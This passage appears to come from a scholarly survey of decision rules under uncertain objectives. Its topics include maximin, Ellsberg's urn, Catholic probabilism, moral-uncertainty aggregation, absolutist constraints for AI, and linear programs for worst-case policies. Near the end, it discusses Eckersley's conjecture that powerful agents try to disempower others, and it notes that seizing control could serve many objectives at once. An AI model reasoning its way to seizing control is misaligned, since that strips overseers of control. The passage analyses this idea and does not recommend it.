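The first function sets the score of the 80% chance, and the second sets the scores of the two long shots. If one function always gave the lowest figure, it alone would determine every decision, and the agent would maximise an ordinary expected utility. This happens, for instance, if every function in the set is a power of *x* with an exponent between 0 and 1.

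This solution to the scale problem works only if all outcomes are amounts of one good, such as money, and every utility function rises with the amount. The functions can then differ in their attitudes to risk, but they all rank more above less. Candidate objectives often differ on which outcomes are good at all. Someone could still convert other goods into dollars by working out, for each objective, how much money would be as good as a new park, say. But the choice of unit can then affect which objective determines the minimum. An objective that places a high value on money will give the park a low dollar value, so it will tend to determine the minimum, while measuring in hours of free time might give that role to a different objective. An objective that is indifferent to the chosen good gives the park no value in that unit at all.

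Even so, a yardstick is often easier to agree on than a scale of utility, and the idea has spread beyond lotteries. *Caution and reference effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2024) uses it to explain why people ask more to sell a thing than they would pay to buy it. A cautious person who is unsure whether a mug is worth $4 or $8 to them will pay no more than $4 for it and, if they own it, sell it for no less than $8.

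### From unanimity to a complete ranking

An agent that acts only on unanimous judgements can defend everything it does, but often has no judgement to act on. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues treat unanimity and maximin as two standards of rationality, objective and subjective, that one person can hold together. A choice is objectively rational if the person can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the person that it is wrong. The objective standard can leave options unranked, but the subjective standard has to rank every pair because the person must eventually choose.

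Two conditions connect the standards. *Consistency* requires the complete ranking to keep every unanimous preference. *Caution* requires the agent to rank a certain option at least as high as an uncertain one unless every distribution ranks the uncertain one at least as high. Gilboa and colleagues proved that, given the other axioms, these conditions turn unanimity over a set of probability distributions into maximin over the same set.

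The lottery between $0 and $100, whose certainty equivalents were $50 and $25, illustrates the reasoning. If the alternative is $24, both utility functions favour the lottery, so by consistency the agent takes it. If the alternative is $26, the square-root function favours the money and the ranking is no longer unanimous, so by caution the agent takes the money. The lottery must therefore be worth exactly $25 to the agent, which is its lowest certainty equivalent. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proved that an incomplete ranking of money lotteries that satisfies the other standard axioms has only one cautious completion, which always values a lottery at its lowest certainty equivalent. The completion could not have used Maccheroni's lowest expected utility, because unanimous judgements do not determine the zero or unit of each utility function.

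Caution would require the agent to take $26 over the lottery even if 99 utility functions valued the lottery at $50 and only one valued it at $25. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is extreme and describe what happens without it. If the ranking keeps the other maximin axioms and consistency, the agent can apply maximin to a smaller set within the original one. If it also satisfies full independence, the smaller set shrinks to a single distribution, and the agent maximises ordinary expected utility. The same unanimous judgements are therefore compatible with averaging, maximin and many rules in between, which differ in how they rank options when there is no unanimity.

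### Plans that the agent later abandons

Hedging is easy to defend when the agent chooses once, but harder when the agent learns something partway through. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009) that anyone who accepts the common choices from Ellsberg's urn as rational must also accept choices that most economists would call absurd. A 2008 draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, works through the examples, which carry over directly to the urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow.

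An agent using maximin prefers Ellsberg's bet on "black or yellow", with a lowest expected prize of $67, to his bet on "red or yellow", with $33. Suppose it may switch between them after somebody announces whether the ball is yellow. If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If it isn't, the agent is choosing between black and red. Updating every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule puts the chance of red between one third and 1, and the chance of black between 0 and two thirds. The lowest expected prize is now $33 for red and $0 for black, so the agent switches to "red or yellow", the bet it originally ranked lower.

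An agent that doesn't foresee the switch would pay a dollar for access to the "black or yellow" bet when "red or yellow" was free, then switch to the free bet and finish a dollar poorer whatever the colour of the ball. An agent that does foresee the switch would pay up to $33 not to hear the announcement. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who refuses to look at free data should be embarrassed, especially since a lack of information was the reason for using a set of probabilities.

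The same thing happens with candidate objectives, even without new evidence. If C is certain to be worth 2, the best plan is the coin toss between A and B. But if the coin selects A, an agent that applies maximin again will take C instead, because A could be worth 0. If it can toss again without penalty, it will prefer that to C, but it will face the same choice after every toss and so never act.

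Al-Najjar and Weinstein do not extend their criticism to minimax regret or to acting only on unanimous preferences. They also doubt that people's choices in the urn experiment require a new theory of rationality. People may avoid unknown odds because, outside the laboratory, somebody else often knows or controls those odds. If so, the habit protects people against opponents but is a mistake when nobody has rigged the urn.

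### Rectangular sets and plans made in advance

One remedy is to change the set. Take the chance of yellow from one distribution in the set, and the chances of red and black, given that the ball is not yellow, from another. If every such combination already belongs to the set, the set is *rectangular*. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, proved that an agent satisfying Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms at every stage keeps to its plans exactly when its set is rectangular and it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule. It can then work backwards from the final stage:

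**value now = utility now + discount factor × the lowest expected value at the next step**

The minimum runs over the agent's probabilities for the next step only, and the agent repeats the calculation at every stage.

Ellsberg's urn does not give a rectangular set when the announcement is whether the ball is yellow. The set includes a distribution with no yellow balls and another with no black balls. If we take the chance of yellow from the first and the chances of red and black, given that the ball is not yellow, from the second, the ball is certain to be red, although everyone knows that only a third of the balls are red. Once the set includes this combined distribution, the worst-case value of "black or yellow" is $0. The agent therefore prefers "red or yellow" both before and after the announcement, but it no longer makes the common choice in Ellsberg's problem.

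Epstein and Schneider point out this drawback themselves, using a narrower range for the black balls. They think the condition suits problems in which people naturally form beliefs one step at a time. An investor might believe that the chance of a price rise is between 40% and 60% each day, whatever happened the day before. Beliefs described one step at a time always generate a rectangular set. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, recommend the same enlargement to agents who start from unanimity. They treat the distributions as a panel of experts and add new experts until they have the smallest rectangular set containing the original panel.

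Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent will learn and when. If the announcement were about red instead of yellow, the urn's original set would already be rectangular. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should advise people whatever information they receive, rather than leave out the awkward cases. Enlarging the set lets the theory give advice in those cases, but the agent then guards against distributions it knows to be false.

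For the coin toss, the enlarged set would need a new candidate that matches objective 2 if the coin selects A and objective 1 if it selects B. Under that candidate the toss is worth 0, so the agent takes C at once. This avoids a change of plan, but the agent gives up the hedge and guarantees 2 instead of 2.5. The new candidate is also implausible, because a coin toss has no bearing on which objective is right.

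The other remedy is to choose a whole policy at the start and carry it out. An agent that compares whole policies picks the coin toss, accepts the result and keeps its guarantee of an expected 2.5. With the urn, it bets on "black or yellow" and stays with black after hearing that the ball is not yellow. The agent doesn't need to add anything to the set, but it must be able to bind itself to the policy and work out in advance what to do in every contingency. When a decision has many branches, this planning can take exponentially more work than updating beliefs about the one branch that occurs.

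A binding plan can also make a choice depend on money already spent. Suppose the agent can pay a fee before the draw to add a $100 prize for yellow, and will choose between red and black if the ball is not yellow. With the extra prize, its best plan is to bet on black, which is worth at least $67 minus the fee. Without it, the best plan is to bet on red, which is worth at least $33. The agent will pay a fee of $30 and bet on black, but will refuse a fee of $40 and bet on red. Yet once it learns that the ball is not yellow, it has the same information and faces the same prizes in both cases, apart from the fee already spent. Some theorists have the agent drop certain distributions after the announcement, so that its updated beliefs support the original plan. Here it would drop those that give black a probability below one sixth, but only if it had paid the fee. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply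 that beliefs should change only in response to facts.

How much the objection matters depends on when the agent should apply its rule. Judged at the start, the plan that keeps black has the better worst case, because black and yellow hedge each other. After the announcement, black no longer has that hedge, so red has the better worst case. Expected utility theory gives the same answer at both points, which is an advantage for anyone who can justify a single probability distribution.

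A 2009 reply, *Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling*, argues that many of these criticisms do not apply to newer models of choice under ambiguity, and that Ellsberg's examples are a poor guide to the appeal of such models. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein grant that the standard Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them.

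Newer models also face limits when they value plans step by step. In *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023) proved that any such model must make the agent's dislike of ambiguity independent of how well off it is, provided monotonicity is extended to choices over time in the usual way. This means that adding the same amount of utility in every state can't change how much the agent dislikes ambiguity. Maxmin expected utility already has this property, but models in which wealthier people worry less about unknown odds do not.

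## Moral uncertainty and the pull of the strictest theory

### Doubtful sins

Catholic confessors had to give advice on questions that divided theologians. For example, some theologians allowed a merchant who lent money to charge for the profit he had given up, while others called this usury. Schuessler (2026), in *Probabilitas*, explains that scholastic writers called an opinion *probable* if good reasons or competent authorities supported it, so two opposite opinions could both be probable. The opinion that forbade the act was the *safer* one, because nobody sins by abstaining from something that turns out to be allowed.

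The usual advice was to follow either the more probable opinion or the safer one, and people had to follow the safer one only where a mistake could do grave harm. In 1577 Bartolomé de Medina, a Dominican professor at Salamanca, proposed a more lenient rule, *probabilism*, which lets a person act on any probable opinion, even if the opposite is more probable. Probabilists argued that a doubtful law does not bind, and that a law remains doubtful as long as there are solid reasons against it. Their opponents replied that this assumes what it needs to prove, since a law with much better support than its denial might bind despite the doubt.

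Other schools drew the line elsewhere. Suppose a respected theologian forbids an act. The rules below follow the definitions in the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Probabilism* and, for the two extremes, Catholic Answers:

| Rule | When a person may still do the act |
|---|---|
| Laxism | The case for permission has at least slight support |
| Probabilism | It has solid support, even if the prohibition has more |
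| Equiprobabilism | It has about as much support as the prohibition |
| Probabiliorism | It has more support than the prohibition |
| Tutiorism, or rigorism | It is most probable, or even certain |

Equiprobabilists were stricter when the doubt was whether an old law had lapsed. The strictest tutiorists, such as the Louvain professor John Sinnich, would not accept even a most probable opinion that an act was permitted. Their rule is close to maximin over opinions, with sin as the worst outcome, but it ignores what is lost by abstaining. Probabilism is more like Levi's test for options, which an option passes if it is best under at least one member of the set.

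Probabilism soon became the common teaching, and its weak point was the standard for a probable opinion. In *Letter V* of his *Provincial Letters*, dated 20 March 1656, Blaise Pascal imagines asking a Jesuit whether he has to fast. The Jesuit finds a ruling that a man who cannot sleep without supper need not fast. Nor does the man have to have a snack in the morning and supper at night instead, since nobody has to change the order of his meals. The Jesuit adds that a single "grave doctor" can make an opinion probable, and that the doctors hardly ever agree, so a person can follow whichever opinion suits him.

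Pascal was writing satire, and the Catholic Encyclopedia sets a stricter standard for a probable opinion. It requires the support of five or six learned and prudent theologians who reached the opinion independently, or of one with very exceptional authority. Probabilists also forbade acting on some probable opinions together. For example, a priest could not, on the same occasion, both eat meat on the grounds that Friday had probably ended and put off Friday's evening prayers on the grounds that it probably had not.

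The disagreement among experts that Pascal mocked also counts against his allies' tutiorism. If theologians disagree on almost every question, strict tutiorism forbids almost everything, just as probabilism permits almost everything.

Popes condemned both extremes. Alexander VII condemned Pascal's letters in 1657, and Innocent XI condemned laxism in 1679. A 1680 decree, translated in Catholic Fidelity's *source of catholic dogma 1200-1300*, required the head of the Jesuits to let members write against probabilism. In December 1690, under Alexander VIII, the Holy Office condemned the proposition that one may not follow even the most probable of probable opinions. Milder forms of tutiorism survived, as did probabilism, which most Catholic moral theologians accepted in the nineteenth century.

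### Four rules for one decision

Philosophers returned to the problem around 2000, this time using numbers. A person's *credence* in a moral theory is the probability they assign to it being right. An option's *choiceworthiness* under a theory is a number measuring how strongly the theory favours it, so a moral theory can serve as a candidate objective.

Suppose a laboratory has a promising drug. It can run a large animal trial, run a small one, do most of the work on cell cultures and use only a few animals, or drop the drug. Its director has 80% credence in a welfare theory that mainly counts the benefit to patients, and 20% in a strict theory that forbids harming animals for research. For now, assume that the two theories share a scale:

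| Option | Welfare theory (80%) | Strict theory (20%) | Expected choiceworthiness | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large trial | 10 | −60 | −4 | −60 |
| Small trial | 9 | −30 | 1.2 | −30 |
| Mostly cell cultures | 7 | −5 | 4.6 | −5 |
| No research | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Following the most probable theory means running the large trial. This rule is simple, but it leaves out the stakes, so we would run the large trial even if the strict theory had 49% credence and scored that trial at minus a million.

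MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a different rule for theories that share a scale. It treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, and selects the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

**expected choiceworthiness = the sum, over all theories, of credence × choiceworthiness**

Here the rule selects the cell cultures. This gives up 3 points under the welfare theory to avoid losing 55 under the strict one, which is worthwhile even at odds of four to one against the strict theory.

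A third approach imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain. The result depends on what happens if they fail to agree. Let the fallback be a lottery in which one theory decides everything, with a probability equal to its credence. That gives an 80% chance of the large trial and a 20% chance of no research, worth 8 under the welfare theory and −48 under the strict one. Only the small trial, worth 9 and −30, beats the fallback under both theories, so the delegates settle on it. (They might do slightly better by agreeing on a lottery, which this example leaves out.)

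Maximin compares the lowest values and selects no research. The four rules have picked four different options from the same table.

### How the strictest theory takes over

Maximin ranks each option by its lowest value, regardless of credences, so the strict theory has as much influence at 20% as it would at one in a billion. The strict theory gives the lowest number in each of the first three rows and ties for lowest in the fourth, so the column of lowest values is identical to the strict theory's column. Maximin therefore ranks the options exactly as the strict theory does.

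The same thing happens whenever one theory scores every option at least as low as its rivals do. Adding theories cannot help, because a new theory can lower an option's minimum score but never raise it. Under a still stricter theory, dropping the drug might also be wrong unless the laboratory closes. If the director finds such a theory and cannot rule it out entirely, it will determine the choice instead.

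Now add a theory that opposes the strict one. It holds that the laboratory has an absolute duty to its patients, and so forbids everything except the large trial. If both theories score each forbidden option at −1,000, all four options have a lowest value of −1,000. Maximin is then indifferent among them, and someone who insists on an option that no theory forbids has nothing left to choose. Grading the violations breaks the tie, but then the theory with the larger negative numbers tends to win. (An AI agent with too wide a set of candidate rewards can end up similarly paralysed.)

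All of this depends on the numbers being comparable. In this example the strict theory scores violations as losses and gives no credit for obeying. Its preferences would be the same if it gave 60 points for dropping the drug and 0 for the large trial, which amounts to adding 60 to its column:

| Option | Welfare theory | Strict theory plus 60 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large trial | 10 | 0 | 0 |
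| Small trial | 9 | 30 | 9 |
| Mostly cell cultures | 7 | 55 | 7 |
| No research | 0 | 60 | 0 |

Maximin now selects the small trial. The strict theory now determines the choice partly because of the convention used to set its zero, and it is hard to see what fact about morality would settle where that zero belongs.

Minimax regret does not depend on each theory's zero point, so on either version of the table it selects the cell cultures, whose regrets are 3 and 5.

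Regret and expected choiceworthiness still need a common unit. When theories share no unit, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend dividing each theory's numbers by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are, before averaging. In the laboratory example, this selects the small trial, as bargaining does.

### Tiny credences and enormous stakes

Expected choiceworthiness can also let an unlikely theory determine the choice, a problem that philosophers call *fanaticism*. Suppose the director gives a credence of one in a million to a theory on which the cells in a culture dish matter as much as people. On that theory, the cell-culture option scores −10 billion and the others score 0. The expected loss is 10,000, which is much larger than any other number in the first table, so the rule now selects the small trial instead of the cell cultures.

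With finite stakes, lowering the credence far enough changes which option has the higher expected value. At one in a trillion, the expected loss is only 0.01 and the cell cultures are again the better choice. Under maximin, no reduction short of zero makes any difference. Infinite stakes remove this contrast, because an infinite loss multiplied by any positive credence is still infinite.

Fanaticism also works through promises. If a one-in-a-million theory gives the large trial a value of plus 10 billion, the expected gain is 10,000 and the rule selects the trial. Maximin ignores the promise, because the large trial's lowest value is still −60. So an averaging agent is exposed to both extravagant threats and extravagant promises, whereas a maximin agent is exposed only to threats. (Pascal's famous wager, that even a small chance of eternal happiness is a reason to live as a believer, is an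 argument from a promise.)

Bargaining limits both kinds of influence. If the delegates for a theory with one-in-a-million credence block every deal, the decision goes to the fallback lottery, which their theory has a one-in-a-million chance of winning.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out that factual uncertainty raises the same difficulty, since a tiny chance of an enormous outcome can dominate a decision even when the person making it is certain which moral theory is correct. This answers the charge that their rule creates the problem, but anyone who uses the rule still has to deal with it.

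### Is it safer to do nothing?

Some cautious rules seem plainly right. A hunter who cannot tell whether the shape in the bushes is a deer or a person should not shoot, even if it is probably a deer. In *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, Alexander Guerrero (2007) extends this reasoning to moral ignorance, arguing that someone who knows they do not know whether a living thing has significant moral status is blameworthy for killing it, unless they believe that something of substantial moral importance compels them to. Medina's followers allowed for similar caution, since great danger to body or soul could override their licence to follow a probable opinion.

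Guerrero's principle is weaker than maximin because of its final clause. A hunter can usually go without dinner, but the laboratory's patients may die without the drug, and saving them is the kind of reason the clause allows. The principle works best where holding back sacrifices little, and in those cases maximising expected choiceworthiness usually leads to caution too.

Whether maximin favours doing nothing can depend on where a theory's zero point is set. In the laboratory example, dropping the drug appears safe because it scores 0 on the welfare theory. If zero is instead the best result that patients could have had, the options score 0, −1, −3 and −10 on that theory. The lowest scores across the theories are then −60, −30, −5 and −10, and maximin selects the cell cultures.

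The theologians noticed that omissions can be wrong too. Someone who is unsure whether they have paid a debt cannot rely on a probable opinion that it has been paid. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia, the prevailing view was that they had to pay at least a part in proportion to the doubt, which is close to paying the expected value of the debt.

### Absolute constraints and cut-offs

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) defends strict prohibitions as a safeguard for AI systems, whether or not any strict moral theory is true. Suppose developers think there is a one-in-a-million chance that they would ever want a system to kill millions of people, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the system has the wrong goals on this point. If it sets out to kill millions of people, the cause is about a thousand times as likely to be wrong goals as good judgement. A ban would therefore almost always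 improve its behaviour.

This argument avoids much of the trouble with maximin because the developers choose a short list of acts that they are confident they never want. It doesn't support banning everything that any one theory forbids. The wording of the list still has to be right, because a system forbidden to kill might make people so miserable that they kill themselves.

Small risks are a further problem. Driving to the supermarket carries some chance of killing a pedestrian, so a ban on any risk of killing would also rule out driving, while a ban only on certain killing would allow far too much. Barrington proposes a calculation in three steps:

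1. Work out how serious a breach of duty to expect from each act, by multiplying the seriousness of each possible breach by its probability.
2. Round the result to the nearest multiple of some fixed amount.
3. Choose the act with the least serious rounded breach, and use expected value to break ties.

The expected breach from driving to the supermarket rounds to zero, so ordinary benefits can justify the drive. Rounding the expected breach also works better than ignoring small probabilities. If one act has a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person and another has the same chance of killing a billion, someone who ignores such small probabilities treats the two acts alike. The expected deaths are 0.000001 and 1,000, and only the first rounds to zero.

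The proposal has a strange consequence. Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is the first, firing kills her but saves many other people. If it is any other, firing only frightens her. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but none to save lives. Suppose a 1% risk of killing one person rounds to zero. Then he should fire, provided enough lives are at stake. Yet if he knew which chamber was loaded, he should not fire, whichever it was. If it were the first, he would be certain to kill Amber, and if it were any other, he would frighten her and achieve nothing.

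This violates Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which says that if you should do something whether or not a fact is true, you should also do it when you don't know whether the fact is true. Barrington accepts the violation, on the grounds that duties change with what the agent knows. But the violation also gives Ronnie a reason not to look inside the revolver, much as an agent using maximin would pay not to hear an announcement about Ellsberg's urn.

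A person could also ignore any moral theory whose credence falls below a cut-off, say 5%. This excludes the one-in-a-million theories, but it makes the result depend on how finely we divide the theories. The strict theory in the laboratory example has 20% credence. If we split it into five versions that disagree about which invertebrates count, each has 4% and all five drop out, leaving only the welfare theory, which favours the large trial. But a single strict theory with 5.1% would stay in, and under maximin it alone would determine the choice.

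We could remedy this by adding up the expected breaches across all five versions before rounding, so that splitting the theory makes no difference. But this requires a common unit for breaches under different theories. Probabilism also has a cut-off, the standard for a probable opinion, which Pascal complained was too low.

### Theories that vote on a trolley problem

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained agents to act on several moral theories that share no common scale. They used simple grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to hit *X* people. The agent can divert it onto another track, where it will hit one person. A utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while a deontological theory counts only the harm the agent causes.

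Their first method, *Nash voting*, gives each theory the same budget of votes and scales those votes by the theory's credence. A separately trained voter for each theory learns to spend the budget to that theory's advantage. In the basic trolley problem, the agent followed whichever theory had the higher credence, however many people were on the track. Each voter had learned to spend its whole budget on its preferred action, because there was no later decision to save votes for. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row and did not know the stakes of the second, the voters spent less on the first if its stakes were low.

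The second method, *variance voting*, uses each theory's actual scores and does not let voters act tactically. It divides the scores by their typical spread across the situations the agent meets, then adds them up, weighted by credence. An unusually large *X* therefore carries unusual weight, and the agent diverted the trolley more often as *X* rose.

A second experiment added a possible compromise:

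| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −*X* | 0 |

Apart from minor artefacts, Nash voting never diverted the trolley, because each voter backed its own favourite action. However, Nash voting sometimes diverted the trolley if the voters had trained without knowing which theory they were competing against. Variance voting readily diverted the trolley when the two credences were fairly close.

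Maximin would also divert the trolley here whenever *X* is more than 2, since the lowest score for diverting is −2 and those for the other options are −4 and −*X*. It would do so even if the utilitarian theory had a credence of one in a billion. Inaction has the most dangerous column in this table, so the theory that condemns it has more influence on the choice.

Variance voting also has a weakness, which Ecoffet and Lehman exposed by adding a "doomsday" action to the basic trolley problem. The action scores −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one, and it is never the best choice under either theory. Adding it still made the agent do nothing in many cases where it would otherwise have diverted the trolley.

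A single decision with ten people on the track shows why. Diverting the trolley scores −1 on both theories, and doing nothing scores −10 on the utilitarian theory and 0 on the deontological one. If we divide each theory's scores by their spread within this decision, the utilitarian theory wins without the doomsday action whenever its credence is above 50%. Adding the action makes the spread of the utilitarian scores about 31 times larger but that of the deontological scores only about 9 times larger, so the utilitarian theory then needs a credence above 77%. Maximin is unaffected because it satisfies Milnor's row adjunction, and Nash voting was unaffected in the experiment.

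Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that the best method depends on the theories and the setting, and that people might still supply a common scale, for instance by judging what an agent should do in a range of cases.

### Conditions that no ranking satisfies

Even a single moral outlook may fail to supply a consistent ranking. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, starts from theorems about populations, including one by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. Four plausible conditions lead round in a circle:

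1. There is some very happy population that is at least as good as any population, however large, whose members' lives are barely worth living.
2. Make everyone in that happy population slightly happier, and add many people whose lives are barely worth living. The result is no worse.
3. If enough people were added, an equal population of the same total size, with lives only a little better than those of the added people, is at least as good.
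4. Making everyone in that equal population slightly happier is an improvement.

Steps 2 to 4 lead to a huge population whose lives are still barely worth living, but which is better than the happy population. That contradicts the first condition, so every complete and consistent ranking violates at least one of the four conditions. Eckersley argues that a parliament of theories cannot escape such results, and neither can a soft minimum, a smooth function that gives most weight to the lowest score. Learning the ranking from people does not help either if the system still learns a complete ranking.

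He proposes that systems making high-stakes decisions should have uncertain objectives instead. One version leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. It must leave at least two of the comparisons in the circle unranked, because if only one were, the others would settle it. The other version assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one is 1/4 or more. For a circle of *k* comparisons, the bound is 1/*k*.

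The agent still has to act when its objectives don't settle which action is better. Eckersley lists doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better action as options, but calls none of them ideal. If the agent can estimate how likely each action is to be best, it could take the most likely one when that action is far enough ahead of the others, and otherwise ask for supervision.

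Maximin would defeat the purpose, because scoring each outcome by its lowest value across a set of objectives gives the agent a single complete ranking, and the theorem applies to that ranking too.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will nearly always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither claim. The second is doubtful if power over others helps with almost any objective, as he says it does for the first kind of agent. An agent might then be unsure which of a hundred objectives is right and still find that seizing control serves all of them.

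## Computing worst-case policies when the reward is uncertain

A person can apply maximin to a table of four options by finding the lowest number in each row and choosing the row where that number is highest. In a Markov decision process the rows are policies, and there are usually too many to list. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are almost 10 million deterministic policies and infinitely many randomised ones. A worst-case rule is practical only if a computer can find the best policy without checking them all. For maximin this is surprisingly easy, provided the agent knows how its actions affect the world and is unsure only about the reward.

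### One linear program for maximin

The trick is to search over occupancy measures instead of policies, because a policy's value under any reward function is simply the sum of occupancy × reward. For a finite list of reward functions, the problem is therefore:

**maximise *t*, subject to *t* ≤ the sum of occupancy × reward, for every reward function on the list**

At the solution, *t* equals the policy's lowest value. The computer also needs constraints to ensure that the occupancies belong to a policy that the agent could follow. These *flow constraints* say that, for each state:

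**visits to the state = probability of starting there + discount factor × expected arrivals**

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, prove that any non-negative numbers satisfying the flow constraints are the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy's probability of taking an action in a state is the action's occupancy divided by the total for the state. Since every expression is linear, finding the worst-case policy is a *linear program*, a kind of problem that standard software solves quickly. With 10 states and 5 actions, this means choosing 50 occupancies instead of comparing about 10 million deterministic policies.

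A two-state example is small enough to solve by hand. A robot starts in a workshop, and at each step it can stay or move to a garden, where it then remains. Objective 1 gives a reward of 1 for every step in the workshop, and objective 2 gives a reward of 1 for every step in the garden. The discount factor is 0.9, so the discounted number of steps totals 10.

Let *u* be the occupancy of "stay" and *v* the occupancy of "leave". The flow constraint for the workshop is *u* + *v* = 1 + 0.9*u*, so *v* = 1 − 0.1*u*. The flow constraint for the garden gives it an occupancy of 9*v*. Objective 1 is therefore worth 1 + 0.9*u*, and objective 2 is worth 9 − 0.9*u*. Raising *u* increases the first value and decreases the second, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal. They are equal at *u* = 40/9, where both are 5. The occupancy of "leave" is then 5/9 out of a total workshop occupancy of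 5, so the robot should leave the workshop with probability 1/9 at each step.

| Policy | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay for ever | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave at once | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Leave with probability 1/9 at each step | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With a single reward function, some policy without randomisation is always among the best. Here the robot gives up most of its guarantee if it can neither randomise nor remember how long it has been waiting. (If it can count, it can spend seven steps in the workshop and then leave, which guarantees 4.78.)

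The robot could also get the same expected values by tossing a weighted coin once, at the start, and staying for ever with probability 4/9 or leaving at once otherwise. Syed and colleagues show that averaging the occupancies always turns such an initial lottery into a policy that randomises at each step and has the same value. In this example the step-by-step policy is also easier to keep to. If the robot recalculates later and ignores what it has already earned, it faces the same problem as at the start and gets one ninth again, whereas a robot whose coin came up "stay for ever" would want to change its plan.

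Engineers often have a continuous range of reward functions instead of a list. If linear inequalities describe the range, it forms a *polytope*, a many-dimensional version of a polygon. A policy's value is always lowest at one of the corners, but there may be too many corners to list. For example, separate upper and lower bounds on 50 rewards produce 2⁵⁰ corners, about a quadrillion.

*Duality* avoids the list. Suppose the engineer knows only that neither room has a negative reward, and that the two rewards add up to at least 1. A robot with an occupancy of 5 in each room earns five times the workshop reward plus five times the garden reward. Multiplying the last inequality by five proves that this is at least 5. Every linear program that looks for a minimum has a *dual*, which looks for the multipliers that prove the highest lower bound, and the two answers coincide. If the rewards *r* satisfy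 *Ar* ≥ *b*, and *x* stands for the occupancies, replacing the minimum by its dual gives a single linear program:

**maximise *b*·*y*, subject to *A*ᵀ*y* = *x*, *y* ≥ 0 and the flow constraints on *x***

The computer chooses the policy and the multipliers *y* together.

When each reward is bounded separately, even this is unnecessary. Occupancies are never negative, so the worst reward function sets every reward to its lower bound. Maximin then amounts to ordinary planning with those rewards, and the upper bounds have no effect on the policy.

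### Planning against hidden sensors

Linear programs become slow to solve on large maps. McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003), worked on a robot that plays laser tag and must cross a hall without being seen. The robot knows where an opponent could put sensors but cannot detect the sensors themselves. Each possible placement defines a candidate cost function that penalises time spent in view.

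They treated the problem as a game of von Neumann's kind, between a planner who picks a policy and an adversary who picks the costs. Their *double oracle* algorithm keeps a short list of policies and a short list of cost functions, and repeats three steps:

1. Solve the small game in which both players use only their lists. The result is a lottery over policies and a set of weights on the cost functions.
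2. Find the best of all policies against those weights and add it to the first list. This is an ordinary planning problem, because the weighted costs add up to one cost function.
3. Find the worst of all cost functions for that lottery and add it to the second list.

The algorithm stops when both additions are already on the lists. Each round produces an upper and a lower bound on the final answer, so a user can stop early and know how large the error might be.

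For the robot in the workshop, suppose the lists start with "stay for ever" and objective 1. The worst objective for staying is objective 2, and the best policy against objective 2 is to leave at once. Once objective 2 and "leave at once" are on the lists, the small game has a value of 5, with equal weights on the two objectives. No policy earns more than 5 against those weights, so the algorithm can stop.

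McMahan and colleagues ran the double oracle algorithm on maps of a hall at Carnegie Mellon University. On a map with 15,255 cells and 92 possible sensor placements, it took 18 seconds and 30 rounds, while a standard solver needed almost two and a half hours for the full linear program. The solver was running short of memory, which exaggerates the gap, but on the smallest map it still took 57 seconds, compared with 2 for the double oracle. The double oracle left most policies and many sensor placements out of its lists.

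This speed depends on the robot not observing its costs. If it could notice a sensor and change course, the planner would have to account for what the robot might learn, which is a much harder problem.

McMahan and colleagues point out that the algorithm doesn't need a real opponent. A welding robot might be assessed by three judges, on speed, power consumption and precision respectively, any of whom could reject it. The same algorithm then maximises the lowest of the three scores. The guarantee covers only expected scores, so a robot that chooses between a fast weld and a precise one with equal probability can still fail one judge's assessment.

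### Learning from an expert without knowing the reward

In *apprenticeship learning*, a program watches an expert and tries to do at least as well, without being told what reward the expert is pursuing. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), assume that the true reward is a weighted average of a few known features, with unknown weights. For a car, the features might be speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The apprentice then maximises:

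**the lowest, over all features, of (apprentice's value − expert's value)**

Checking single features is enough to find the worst case, because the least favourable weighted average puts all the weight on one of them. Every objective here measures performance relative to the expert's, so copying the expert scores 0 on every feature, and the best policy's worst-case score is at least 0. Developers who have demonstrations therefore get a zero point that is less arbitrary than most, although the features still need a common unit.

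Syed and Schapire's algorithm starts with equal weights on the features and finds the best policy for the weighted reward. It then lowers the weight of features on which that policy does well compared with the expert, raises the weight of the others, and repeats. The final policy is a random choice among all the policies found. The number of rounds that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so increasing the features from 3 to 64 multiplies the rounds by less than four.

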